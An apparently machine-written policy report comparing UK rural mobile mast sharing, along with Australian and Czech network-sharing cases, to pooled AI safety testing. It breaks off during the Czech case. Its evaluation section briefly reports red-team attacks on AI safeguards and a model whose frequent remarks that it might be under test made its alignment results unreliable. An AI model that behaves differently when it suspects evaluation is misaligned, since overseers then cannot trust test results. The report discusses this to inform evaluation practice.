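# Rural mobile network sharing as a model for shared AI safety testing: which cost and access terms carry over

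## Why competitors share masts, and what testing an AI model involves

Mobile network operators, which run phone networks on licensed radio frequencies, compete for the same customers. Where people live close together, customers bring in enough to pay for several networks. In remote countryside they often do not, so rival operators may put their equipment on one mast and share the cost. The UK's Shared Rural Network, a joint programme of the operators and the government, works this way. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are also rivals, and each must test its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. If rival operators can share masts where none could profit alone, can AI developers share safety testing, and on which of the same terms?

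### What operators share

According to the UK National Audit Office's *Supporting mobile connectivity* (2024), a working mast site has a mast with at least one antenna, which exchanges radio signals with phones; a power supply; and "backhaul", the fibre, copper or wireless link to the operator's main network. Before construction, someone must also find the land and persuade its owner, the planning authority and often the neighbours. An operator faces most of these costs whether 40 or 4,000 people live within range.

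Operators can share such a site passively or actively. In passive sharing, they use the same location, mast, power supply and cabinets, but each keeps its own radio equipment. In active sharing, they also share the radio equipment and sometimes the radio frequencies, or spectrum. The Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, BEREC (2019), classes elements as active if they generate, amplify and control the signal, and as passive if they cannot process or convert it. BEREC also counts national roaming, in which one operator's customers use another operator's network, as active sharing.

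Active sharing generally saves more money than passive sharing but leaves the partners less independent. An operator that shares radio equipment cannot replace it when it likes, so it has less room to offer better coverage than its partners, and a software fault can cut off the customers of several companies at once. Under EU law, according to BEREC's *Report on Infrastructure Sharing as a lever for ECN/ECS Environmental Sustainability* (2025), authorities may require operators to share passive infrastructure or agree on local roaming where economic or physical obstacles stop the market from building networks and people have little or no service. They may require active sharing only if sharing passive infrastructure does not solve the problem.

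Operators might share in two kinds of area. A partial not-spot is covered by at least one operator but not all of them, so residents have a signal only with the right company. A total not-spot is covered by none. The communications regulator Ofcom's *Connected Nations update* (2026) put good 4G coverage in January 2026 at 84% of UK land from every operator and 96% from at least one, which leaves about 12% in partial not-spots and 4% in total not-spots. Ofcom still counts four networks, but two of their owners have merged, and the UK government's press release *Signal all the way!* (December 2025) lists three operators: EE, Virgin Media O2 and VodafoneThree. Coverage by 5G, the newer technology, is again weaker in rural areas. Ofcom's December figures, summarised in Jackson's *Gigabit broadband reaches 90 Percent of UK as 5G tops 97 Percent* (2026), show outdoor 5G coverage of 73% to 97% of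 premises, depending on the network.

### When sharing a mast pays

Suppose a site costs 100, each operator's own radio equipment costs 20, and each operator would earn 50 from customers there. An operator that builds alone spends 120 and loses 70. If four operators share the site passively, each spends 45 (25 for its quarter of the site and 20 for its radio equipment) and gains 5.

In general, each operator's gain is *e* − *r* − *S*/*n*, where *e* is what it earns, *r* is the cost of its radio, *S* is the cost of the site and *n* is the number of operators that share it. Passive sharing reduces only the last term. With these figures, the site is profitable only if all four operators share it. Three would each spend about 53 and lose about 3, so one refusal is enough to stop the mast from being built.

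Now suppose each operator earns only 30. Each still pays 45, so each loses 15. Splitting the bill differently cannot help, because the four together spend 180 and earn 120. They need a subsidy of 60 to break even. Active sharing might remove the shortfall instead. If one set of radio equipment costing 20 could serve all four, their joint cost would fall to 120, exactly what they earn. A shared set would probably cost more than 20, but the example is consistent with the larger savings from active sharing that national regulators reported to BEREC.

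The example holds earnings fixed, but a real operator with the only signal in a valley may win customers from its rivals, and it gives up that advantage when it lets them onto the mast. BEREC treats the hope of such gains as a central reason why operators extend their networks, so it asks regulators to compare a sharing deal with what the operators would build without it. BEREC accepts that sharing may be indispensable where an operator would build nothing on its own. If each operator would have built anyway, the deal saves money but may also remove a reason to compete. For AI, the equivalent question is whether the testing would happen, and be done as well, if each developer paid for its own.

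### What an evaluation is made of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what an evaluation depends on: computing power, access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all of these available. That list could also include trained people and, for the most sensitive work, a secure place to do it. Some of these would be much easier to share than others.

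Test sets are the easiest to share, because any number of developers can run the same one at the same time without wearing it out. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, one of the sources of data for *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), has 89 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work in many steps. Each agent attempts every task five times, which yields a success rate for each task instead of a single pass or fail. Test sets do go out of date, though. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the Singapore AI Safety Institute's statement of research priorities following a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, describes a cycle in which researchers introduce new tests, then improve them, and developers game or saturate them. A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so their scores no longer show which is better. Whoever runs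 a shared test set therefore has to keep paying for new tasks.

Testers also need to give an agent a computing environment to act in. They usually build an isolated one with copies of the files, programs and websites the task requires, so that a mistake or an attack does no harm outside it. Some abilities can be observed only in the real world. For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers had an agent develop an iPhone app and submit it to Apple for review. The main run cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on having the agent check over ten days whether Apple had finished its review.

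Computing time is the easiest part of testing to price. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the total for 242 agent runs on a public leaderboard at about $46,000, or $190 a run. Longer and harder tests cost more, but a company whose systems cost billions of dollars can pay bills of this size without help. Computing time alone therefore gives developers little reason to look for partners.

The human comparison is a better candidate for sharing. A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes a widely used benchmark that grades software tasks by how long they take human professionals: seconds to answer a question, minutes to write a function, hours to implement a complex protocol. Researchers have also compared models with PhD-level experts on virology laboratory problems. Recruiting, paying and timing the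 experts is a fixed cost, because testers can reuse the results for every later model. As with the site in the mast example, each member's share of that cost shrinks as more members join.

Specialist staff are harder to share among several developers because they need time with each model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The developer's staff also spend time setting up accounts, safeguards and contracts. Charnock and colleagues expect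 common standards to reduce the time spent negotiating terms. Mobile operators make a similar saving when they share masts, because one set of site paperwork can replace several.

Testing needs secure premises when the material is too sensitive for a developer to send out. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries, where firms screen outside inspectors beforehand, escort them, and let them read documents in rooms on site. A shared building could spare each developer some of the expense of these arrangements, but it would also put several rivals' secrets in one place.

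Much of the staff time goes on red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites a public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Red teaming can show that a safeguard breaks but not that it holds, because the model might do worse than anything testers find. Testing is also harder when models recognise that they are being tested. When the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned so often that it might be under test that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how well it acts on the goals and values its makers intend.

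Results also depend on the set-up, such as which tools the model has and how hard testers try to draw out its abilities. The institute therefore wants every evaluation report to record the system version, environment, task, success criteria and methods used to draw out those abilities. If two developers test in-house with different set-ups, their scores may not be comparable. A shared facility could hold the set-up constant, which would be a benefit even if it saved nobody money.

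### How far into the model an evaluator can see

The remaining part of an evaluation is the model itself. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to anything a user types, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download the model and test or alter it without permission. Developers that keep their weights secret decide who may test their models and how deeply. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

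| Level | What the evaluator can do | What this adds to the test | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Finds dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release | Relatively little, since the internals stay hidden |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on chosen data | Gives more exact estimates and brings out hidden behaviour | Outsiders may work out the model's size and design |
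| White-box | Examine and change the model's internal workings in full, and set the goal of further training | Can reveal dangerous behaviour that prompts miss entirely | Outsiders may reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights |

A developer that grants only black-box access may still let evaluators switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or query a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Even so, evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts a user might type. Deeper access allows better tests but increases the losses if something leaks. Developers can limit this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and having evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site.

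These safeguards do not fully deal with what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who examine models for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Using the same staff for every company makes a shared facility cheaper, but it also increases this risk. Four mobile operators can share a mast for years and learn little about each other's customers or plans, whereas an evaluator with white-box access directly examines the product the developer sells.

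A developer or an evaluator may have access to a shared testing facility but little control over what happens there. Adan and colleagues examined a 2025 joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the cases Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, data, money or model access behind it had at most partial independence.

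### The terms to compare

Free riding, or benefiting from something others have paid for, is a danger in both mast sharing and shared AI testing. BEREC warns that when one partner in a shared network invests, the others are likely to get part of the gain, so each has less reason to invest. AI developers could free ride more easily than network operators, because operators can keep a non-payer's radio off a mast they share, but developers cannot stop a rival from using a test set they have published.

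A sharing agreement has to deal with this, and with much else, through its terms. Some of them settle who pays:

- the split, meaning the share of the common cost that each member bears;
- overruns, meaning who covers the difference when the work costs more than planned;
- subsidy, meaning what public money pays for and on what conditions;
- repayment, meaning whether any of that money goes back if the project costs less or earns more than expected.

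Other terms settle who gets in:

- reciprocity, meaning whether a member that uses what the others have built must open its own in return;
- newcomers, meaning whether a company that did not pay at the start may join later, and at what price;
- confidentiality, meaning what members may learn about one another and who keeps it from spreading;
- a minimum standard, meaning the least that the shared service must deliver.

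## The UK Shared Rural Network: its terms and its results

Before the Shared Rural Network, the UK government tried to fill rural not-spots by hiring a company to install masts. That scheme, the Mobile Infrastructure Project, ended in 2016 after delivering 75 of a planned 575 masts, according to the National Audit Office. For the Shared Rural Network, officials wanted the mobile operators to deliver the coverage instead and face penalties if they failed. Dean Creamer, then head of Building Digital UK, the government agency that oversees the programme, explained this reasoning to MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024).

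### How the deal arose

In December 2018 Ofcom was preparing to auction licences for new frequencies. It proposed coverage obligations, licence conditions that require an operator to cover a set share of the country. Up to two winning bidders would have taken on these obligations in exchange for cheaper licences, according to *Shared rural network brings together public and private funding to improve coverage* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Customers of the other operators would have gained little.

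National roaming would have helped every operator's customers, but EE objected that rivals that had invested less in the countryside would benefit unfairly from its investment, according to ISPreview's *BT Defends Cost Proposals for Sharing Rural UK Mobile Sites* (2020).

The operators then offered the Shared Rural Network as an alternative to the auction obligations. Morgan (2019), then culture secretary, told Ofcom in *In principle support for the Shared Rural Network (SRN) proposal* that the offer was conditional on Ofcom dropping the obligations. Ofcom did so, and the government and the four operators signed the deal in March 2020. The prospect of regulation therefore helped bring four rivals to an agreement. The operators also won easier terms during the talks. In October 2019 the plan was for each operator to cover 92% of UK land by 2025 (ISPreview, 2019). The final deal required 88%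 by June 2024 and 90% by January 2027.

The government defended its choice of the Shared Rural Network over auction discounts in *Shared Rural Network (SRN)* (2021), a notice from DCMS, the department then in charge. The discounts could have cost up to £800 million and would have brought two operators to 90% coverage. The Shared Rural Network would cost the government just over £500 million and bring all four operators to 90%. However, bidders might not have claimed the full £800 million in discounts.

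### Three parts and who pays for them

The National Audit Office puts the planned cost at £1.033 billion over 20 years, including building and running the masts.

| Part | What it involves | Who pays | Planned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial not-spots | Each operator extends its own 4G network into areas where at least one rival already has a signal | Operators | £532m |
| Emergency-service masts | Masts built for the emergency services also carry commercial signals from all operators | Government | £180m |
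| Total not-spots | New shared masts in parts of Scotland that have no signal | Government | £301m |
| Management | Government's own costs of running the programme | Government | £20m |

The Home Office owns the emergency-service masts and planned up to 292 of them in remote places for the emergency services' new 4G network, which EE runs. Before an upgrade, a mast served only EE's customers and people calling 999, according to ISPreview. Of the £180 million, £127 million was for the Home Office to adapt the masts and £53 million for the operators' equipment.

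The programme's 95% target counts land with a signal from at least one operator. Each operator's own obligation is lower, at 90%, because the networks do not cover exactly the same land, and an area that only one operator reaches still counts towards the 95%. Each operator was to reach 88% with its own money, then gain at least one percentage point from the emergency-service masts and another from the new masts in total not-spots.

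The £532 million that GSMA describes as a joint investment in equipment on each other's masts was an estimate of what four separate companies would spend, not a common fund. According to Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network Coverage Obligations* (2024), each operator undertook to reach 88% "using their own investment". The National Audit Office adds that the operators decided for themselves where to build, and that their jointly owned company had no role in this part of the programme. The operators never had to agree how to split the total, and one that overspent could not bill the others.

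It is also uncertain whether the operators spent that much. They reported spending over £500 million by September 2024, according to the UK government's *Shared Rural Network (SRN) progress update* (2024). But in *50 Government funded rural 4G mobile mast upgrades now LIVE in England*, Jackson (2026) still describes the amount invested as unclear.

### The dispute over EE's masts

The operators planned to open their existing masts to one another and pay for access, as TechRadar's *Shared Rural Network talks derailed by access fee row* explains, so they had to agree on a price. If everyone charges the same fee, the operator with the most masts in the right places receives more than it pays. That operator was EE, so a high fee suited EE and a low one suited its rivals.

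According to Computer Weekly, EE's owner, BT, proposed charges that reflected each site's current value, its construction cost, and the work of obtaining planning permission and the landowner's consent. The BBC's *Mobile operators clash on 'notspots' costs* cites a Financial Times report that BT wanted 250% more than the existing commercial rate and wanted to include 320 masts it had not yet built. O2's chief executive warned that the fees might make the project unviable, and an industry insider told the BBC that operators could build their own masts for less. Marc Allera of BT compared the plan to making Sainsbury's give shelf space in a new rural superstore to Tesco, Lidl and Asda.

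Both sides had a reasonable case. EE had taken the risk of building in thinly populated areas, and access at cost would have let its rivals catch up without taking that risk. But no rival would pay EE more than the alternative would cost. In the earlier example, where a site costs 100, a rival that would otherwise build alone might pay EE up to 100 for a place on its mast. If the three rivals build one site together, each pays about 33, so EE cannot charge any of them more than that.

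Vodafone, O2 and Three did build together. According to The Mobile Network's *Fair share?*, they planned 222 new sites in partial not-spots. Each company would build 74 and use all 222, with its own equipment on every site. Because each contributed the same number of sites, any fees they charged one another would largely cancel out, so they had much less reason to argue about the price. The same article also reports BT's denial that it was charging too much.

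In the earlier example, one operator's refusal was enough to stop the mast being built, because the three remaining operators would each spend about 53 (33 on the site and 20 on radio equipment) and earn only 50. Under the licence obligation, however, an operator that stays out to save 3 may miss its coverage target and face a fine, so a small loss on a mast can be worth accepting.

EE mostly relied on its own network, and the UK government credits it with upgrading or building more than 1,600 masts. The licence allowed this because the obligation is to cover land, which an operator can do without sharing anything. Ofcom counts coverage from a new mast built alone, a taller mast, a stronger signal or extra frequencies on an existing site.

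The other three later said the lack of agreement on shared infrastructure was one reason for their slow progress. The day before the June 2024 deadline, ISPreview's *BT Does Deal to Share Rural UK Mobile Masts with O2* (2024) reported that BT was in advanced talks to let O2 and Vodafone use some of EE's remote masts. By then BT's rivals were legally required to extend their coverage, so keeping them off EE's masts would protect less of EE's lead than it had in 2020.

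### The terms of the public grants

Sharing was much closer in the publicly funded parts. Here the government dealt with Digital Mobile Spectrum Limited, a joint company that the four operators owned in equal shares and that now trades as Mova, as Computer Weekly's *UK government upgrades over 50 existing mobile masts across nations* notes. The operators repurposed this existing company. It oversees the work, claims the grants and passes them on to the operators.

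DCMS gave the joint company a £354 million grant without holding a competition. The department argued that only a company owned by all the operators could guarantee a signal for every operator's customers, draw up a joint radio plan and handle commercially sensitive information lawfully. A radio plan sets out where the masts will go and what area each will cover. To draw one up together, rivals have to share network information they would normally keep from each other. Competition law restricts such exchanges, and the joint company gave the operators a controlled way to make them.

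The grant covers costs and allows no profit. The operators pay first, and the joint company then claims for eligible items, with evidence of the spending and the milestones reached. The agreement runs for 20 years from February 2021, with construction in the first six. DCMS expected the operators to use existing infrastructure where they could and to return the savings to the government.

If costs rise, the operators pay the difference. The grant agreement makes no allowance for inflation, and Creamer told the Public Accounts Committee that the public contribution was capped. But the government directly funds the Home Office's work on its own emergency-service masts, so it bears any overrun there. By late 2023, inflation and VAT that the Home Office could not reclaim had added about £44 million to their estimated cost. Operators may also seek relief from the 90% obligation if costs are excessive.

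In August 2020 the government required each operator to send Ofcom a radio plan showing how it would meet its obligations. In *Shared Rural Network*, Marnick told Three that Ofcom would use Three's plan to decide whether the 90% obligation should be subject to a "proportionate reduction". Ofcom could therefore compare any later request for relief with what Three had originally said it would build.

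Under the agreement, if a subsidised site becomes commercially viable for an operator, the government stops paying that operator's running costs and can recover part of what it paid for construction. This allows for places that had too few customers in 2021 but might have enough ten years later. It also reduces an operator's reward for finding those customers, since part of the gain goes back to the government.

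A company that enters the mobile market later must be able to buy wholesale access to the grant-funded sites, but DCMS's notice gives it no such right on masts that the operators paid for themselves. It would have to negotiate with EE, for example, for a place on a mast that EE had funded.

The government also made the operators buy services for the new masts jointly, under public procurement rules, instead of through their usual suppliers. The aim was to keep the contracts open to competition, but the operators took a long time to agree on common specifications. Some joint purchases failed, and the operators went back to their own suppliers. The National Audit Office expected the purchasing to finish in July 2024, more than two years late.

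### What the licences require

Each operator agreed to have its coverage obligation written into its spectrum licence. Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its global income for a breach, although Creamer noted that any penalty must be reasonable. Each company answers only for its own coverage, so Vodafone is not fined if Three falls short.

An area counts as covered if the network supports an uninterrupted 90-second call outdoors and a download speed of at least 2 megabits per second. Operators predict their coverage with computer models of their masts and the terrain. Ofcom then drives vehicles with measuring equipment around the country to check that the predictions are accurate to within about 3 decibels.

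The licences also restrict where the coverage comes from. For the 88% obligation, an operator had to add its new coverage mainly in partial not-spots or from masts located in them, and it could not count coverage that public money had paid for. Without these rules, an operator might have filled only the cheapest gaps and relied on the government's masts to meet the rest of its target. Each operator also had its own target for each nation, because the operators started from different positions. In Scotland, Three had to reach 72% by June 2024 and Vodafone 76%.

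According to the National Audit Office, the operators had to finish extending coverage in partial not-spots only if the government also funded coverage in total not-spots. Sarah Munby, then the senior official at the responsible department, told the Public Accounts Committee that the government could not keep the privately funded half, which was good value, and drop the publicly funded half, which was harder to justify, because the operators had agreed to both as a single deal.

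### Late masts and an early target

In October 2023 Three, Virgin Media O2 and Vodafone told Building Digital UK that they would probably miss the June 2024 deadline, and they asked to discuss an 18-month extension. In January 2024 EE announced that it had already met its obligation. Wood (2024) reported in *UK government denies operators' request for SRN extension* that the government refused the extension. Creamer's reason was that starting to move the deadline would weaken the legal responsibility ministers had deliberately placed on the operators.

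Refusing the extension seems to have worked. Ofcom found that EE, Virgin Media O2 and Vodafone had met the 88% obligation on time, but that Three had missed both that obligation and its target for Scotland. On 22 August, Three told Ofcom that it had since reached both. Three had asked for an 18-month extension but was, by its own account, less than eight weeks late.

Total coverage also rose quickly around the deadline. The share of UK land with a 4G signal from at least one operator grew by only 1.3 percentage points in the three years to September 2023, reaching 92.7%. The latest figure Creamer had in April 2024 was 93.2%, and by that September Ofcom's figure was 94.9%. Reporting delays may make the rise look steeper than it was, but the operators clearly completed a lot of work in the last months. The programme passed 95% coverage more than a year before its December 2025 target, according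 to FarmingUK's *Fifty rural mobile masts upgraded as farmers struggle for signal* (2026).

Public money contributed very little to that result. Only 16 emergency-service masts were live in August 2024, and the first new mast in a total not-spot was not due until 2025. Most of the gain came from the operators' own work, done under threat of a fine. Some came from outside the programme, because the Scottish government had paid £29 million to bring 4G to 55 places with no coverage.

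It is harder to say what the operators would have done without the deal. 4G coverage from all four rose from 6% of UK land in 2014 to 66% in 2018, when the technology was still fairly new, but only to 69% by 2020. It began to rise faster again under the programme. This is consistent with DCMS's claim that the market alone would not fill the gaps, but doesn't prove it.

The publicly funded parts were far behind schedule. The Home Office had planned to make 75 masts available to the operators by January 2024 but had managed nine, one of which was in public use. The agreement giving the operators access to these masts was signed in December 2022, over two years later than planned. Over the two financial years to March 2024, government spending on masts was expected to be almost £62 million, or 79%, below plan.

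The operators had more trouble with the new masts in Scotland, where they replaced their plan twice. They drew up the first plan, for 316 sites, from their desks during the COVID-19 pandemic and concluded they could not deliver it. The government approved a second plan, for 315 sites, in May 2022. When the operators looked more closely that summer, they found 37 of those sites impossible and another 186 very difficult. At least 36 would need helicopters to bring in materials. In July 2023 they agreed a third plan, for up to 265 sites, and the joint company warned that even this would cost more than the grant.

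The government lacked the information to judge that warning properly. Building Digital UK considered the joint company's financial information too limited for planning, and the government's independent assessor struggled to get data from the operators. Officials could not tell the auditors how many masts the operators had built for the partial not-spots. Creamer told MPs that getting information was difficult because the government wanted the operators to compete fiercely, and they were reluctant to hand over commercially sensitive figures. The joint company had given the operators a safe way to share information with each other, but nobody had set up an equally good way for them to share it with the government, which was providing funding.

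This mattered less where the operators spent their own money, because Ofcom could measure the coverage they achieved and the government did not need to know what each mast had cost. The government did need cost information for the grants. Creamer said in April 2024 that a new agreement on cost information was in place. In a report the next month, the committee still called for better cost information from the operators and judged public reporting of mobile coverage "not fit for purpose" (summarised in Bicheno, 2024, *UK Parliament slams government oversight of SRN*).

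### Objections to the masts and doubts about their benefits

Campaigners in the Highlands objected to masts in wild landscapes, to the noise and fumes of diesel generators on sites without mains electricity, and to the expense of flying in fuel by helicopter for places where hardly anyone lived. The John Muir Trust, a charity that protects wild land, led much of the opposition, and some landowners refused access for similar reasons. Highland Council handled about 70% of the planning applications for the new masts with a small planning staff. It also worried that it would have to pay for fuel and repairs, although Creamer told MPs that the operators would pay for these.

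The government's main answer was that masts also serve people who pass through. A walker who falls on a hillside or a driver who breaks down on an empty road needs to call for help even if nobody lives nearby. That is a good argument for a mast on a popular route but not for one in a glen that few people visit.

The government's business case put the programme's benefits at £1.352 billion, or £1.60 for every £1 of cost. Based on that ratio, *Accounting Officer Assessment* (Healey, 2022), the formal assessment by the department's top official, found no concerns about value for money. However, the National Audit Office pointed out that the business case contained little evidence on the benefits in remote and thinly populated areas, where masts cost the most. An average of £1.60 could conceal many masts worth much less than they cost. A 2024 study by the consultancy FarrPoint for EE valued the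 social and economic benefits of four completed sites at between £249,000 and £6.9 million each.

The auditors also doubted that the minimum standard would stay good enough. Ofcom set it in 2018, and its 2 megabits per second is too slow for a group video call. Officials replied that most new coverage would be faster and that the operators could upgrade the masts later. Creamer warned that raising the standard midway would be one of the quickest ways to lose control of the budget.

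### The 2025 renegotiation

By 2025 the masts planned for total not-spots were going to cost more than the grant, many communities opposed them, and the 95% target was already met. The operators had also finished most of their own part, so a smaller public programme no longer put the private investment at much risk. The government therefore had reason to change the plan, and in June 2025 it agreed a new deal with the operators.

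| | 2020 deal | 2025 deal |
|---|---|---|
| New coverage required in total not-spots | 1% of UK land | At least 0.2% |
| Maximum grant for this part | £300.7m | £150m |
| Each operator's obligation for January 2027 | 90% of UK land | 89.2% |
| Planned new masts | 265 in the 2023 plan | Up to 44 |

The 89.2% figure comes from Ofcom's *Shared Rural Network (SRN) coverage obligations*. It is lower than the old 90% because the contribution from total not-spots was cut from 1 percentage point to 0.2. The number of masts comes from UKTN's *Shared Rural Network achieves new milestone* (2025).

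The government estimated that the smaller programme would keep 68% of the original benefits for half the cost, because the operators would build only the most useful masts. A site could qualify by serving at least 192 premises, or just one that had no coverage at all, or by covering 14 kilometres of road or 1.2 kilometres of railway. Popular walking areas, identified through data from the fitness app Strava, could also qualify. Other sites could qualify for reasons that are harder to measure, such as safety on a dangerous coast or a connection for a wind farm. The government asked the operators to consider only sites without significant local opposition.

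Based on the government's estimate, the new deal delivers about 36% more benefit per pound of grant than the original, but it covers less land. Each percentage point of UK land takes £500 million or more in grant under the new terms, compared with about £300 million under the original ones. This comparison understates the cost of the original deal, since the joint company had already said that the original sum would not be enough. Still, it shows that the two sides moved from paying for area to paying mainly for coverage in places that people use. The UK government's *Update on Shared Rural Network total not-spots project* presents the change as a response to local communities and does not mention the cost overrun.

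Payment now depends on results as well as costs. The operators can receive at most £106.6 million if they add only the minimum 0.2%, and the full £150 million only if they reach 0.3%. They must also supply costs and forecasts for every site, and warn Building Digital UK when a site has used, or looks likely to use, more than 90% of its budget, so that officials can review it before the money runs out. These terms fill much of the information gap that the auditors had criticised.

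The 2020 deal required the operators to cover cost overruns. When a large overrun approached, the government accepted a fifth of the original coverage target as the new minimum and halved the maximum grant. Public spending stayed within its cap, but people who would have used the cancelled masts lost the promised coverage. The clause on excessive costs had made this likely from the start, because an operator that could ask for relief had little reason to absorb a very large loss.

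### The programme in late 2026

By 24 November 2026, according to Jackson, 175 publicly funded upgrades to existing masts were live, and up to 18 more were due before the main building phase ends in January 2027. Even with all 18, the total would be about two-thirds of the 292 emergency-service masts in the original plan. Building Digital UK had dropped 15 of those masts by late 2023 as poor value or technically impractical, and Creamer told MPs in 2024 that about 170 would deliver most of the expected coverage. According to UKTN, coverage from every operator exceeded 81% of UK land by December 2025. The target for the end of the programme is 84%.

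Many farmers have noticed little improvement. In a National Farmers' Union survey of 642 farmers and growers, cited by FarmingUK, 17% reported reliable coverage in all outdoor areas of their farms. Officially, 4G covers 96% of UK land. Both figures can be right, because the official one counts land reached by at least one operator, whereas a farmer usually has a contract with one company and needs a signal in every field. But the survey figure was 22% a year earlier, and it is hard to see why it fell while measured coverage rose.

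Vodafone and Three merged in 2025, so three companies instead of four can now split the cost of any future mast that the operators pay for themselves. Ofcom's *Public Wireless Network Licence* records the transfer of Vodafone's licence to the two companies jointly on 4 June 2025. When Ofcom agreed the obligations in 2020, it told the operators that they could not trade them away, and that after a merger it would put the obligations into another suitable licence. Its published targets for January 2027 still list Vodafone and Three separately.

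Satellites may reduce the need for such masts. In 2021 DCMS ruled them out because they could not offer the same service at the same price. Virgin Media O2 launched a satellite service in February 2026 and, according to BTW Media's *UK rural mobile coverage inches forward*, claims that it raised the company's reach from 89% to 95% of UK land. The service works only on some phones and has limited capacity, so it cannot yet replace a mast. But it could handle an emergency message from an empty hillside, and emergencies were a large part of the government's case for the most remote sites.

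## What competition law lets rivals share

The UK operators agreed the Shared Rural Network with the government. Operators that make a sharing deal among themselves still have to satisfy competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals that would raise prices, worsen service or reduce choice. Authorities in Australia and the EU have examined rural and regional deals closely, and their decisions give some idea of what AI developers could share.

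### Two regional deals in Australia

Telstra is the largest of Australia's three national mobile operators, followed by Optus and then TPG, which has few masts outside the cities. In February 2022 Telstra and TPG agreed to share a network in regional areas and on the edges of cities, where about 17% of Australians live.

The Australian Competition Tribunal's *Summary of Reasons for Determination* (2023) describes three linked agreements. Telstra would carry TPG's 4G and 5G traffic on its own radio equipment. TPG would let Telstra use part of its spectrum in this zone and in more remote areas. TPG would also hand over 169 mast sites and shut down its other 580 in the zone. TPG's coverage would rise at once from 96% to 98.8% of the population. In the cities, the two companies would keep separate networks.

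The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) refused to authorise the deal between Telstra and TPG in December 2022, although the deal looks like a good case for sharing because TPG had little prospect of matching Telstra's regional network alone. The ACCC could authorise the deal only if it was satisfied that the deal was unlikely to lessen competition substantially, or that the public benefits would outweigh the harm, so any serious doubt counted against the companies.

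In *Telstra Corporation Limited and TPG Telecom Limited merger authorisation application (MA1000021)* (2022), the ACCC accepted that a better TPG network would probably increase competition at first, but it expected the gain to fade. Telstra already had the most spectrum, and extra spectrum is the cheapest way to add capacity, so its rivals would have to spend more on masts to keep up. Optus would then have less reason to invest in regional 5G, and Telstra would face less pressure to improve. TPG would have to rebuild its regional network if it left the deal. The ACCC also worried that the companies would exchange commercially sensitive information "with limited safeguards".

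The Tribunal upheld the refusal in June 2023, though it thought the ACCC had applied the law wrongly. Telstra and TPG had asked for permission only for Telstra to use TPG's spectrum, so the Tribunal held that it should weigh the effects of that alone. On this basis, the deal strengthened Telstra and did little for TPG. In case this approach was wrong, the Tribunal also weighed the whole deal, and found the decision "more finely balanced". It accepted that TPG would compete better even while depending on Telstra's network, and that closing at least 550 masts would save money. It still decided against the deal because of the likely damage to Optus's investment. In a market with three operators, a weaker Optus would leave Telstra freer to raise prices and put off upgrades. The Tribunal said this was its concern, rather than protecting Optus for its own sake.

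Telstra and TPG's network-sharing deal could have lasted 20 years. The companies offered to seek fresh approval after eight, but the Australian Competition Tribunal thought Optus might suffer irreversible harm before then. The Tribunal added in its full reasons, *Applications by Telstra Corporation Limited and TPG Telecom Limited (No 2)* (2023), that a shorter agreement would give some protection, because authorities could review the effects sooner and other operators could compete for the contract when it ended.

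TPG then made a very similar deal with Optus. It again exchanged spectrum for use of its partner's regional radio network, gave up most of its own regional masts and kept its city network. The agreements run for 11 years, and TPG can extend them by five. In September 2024 the ACCC (2024) announced that it would not oppose them.

The main difference was that sharing with Telstra would have strengthened the market leader, while sharing with Optus strengthened the leader's nearest rival. The ACCC concluded that any loss of competition would occur mostly where TPG was not a significant competitor and was unlikely to become one. It also expected TPG's spectrum to help Optus extend 5G. Optus (2024) promised 1,500 regional 5G sites by the end of 2028 and 2,444 by the end of 2030.

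The legal test was also easier to pass for Optus and TPG. Telstra and TPG had asked for formal authorisation, so the ACCC had to be satisfied that their deal was acceptable. For the Optus deal, the ACCC considered only whether it was likely to lessen competition substantially.

The ACCC had predicted in 2022 that a deal with Optus would also weaken TPG's incentive to invest in regional masts, but it evidently did not consider this decisive. Sharing almost always makes some firm invest less, so an authority has to ask how much the lost investment would have mattered and whether the strongest firm still faces real competitive pressure.

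### Czech upgrades and New Zealand's shared masts

The Czech case concerned a network-sharing deal that had been running since 2011 between T-Mobile and O2, the two largest of the country's three operators. T-Mobile ran the shared network in the west. O2 ran it in the east until O2's owner split off the infrastructure company CETIN, which took over that role. Each operator therefore relied on the other's equipment in about half the country. Vodafone, the third operator, complained to the European Commission in May 2015.

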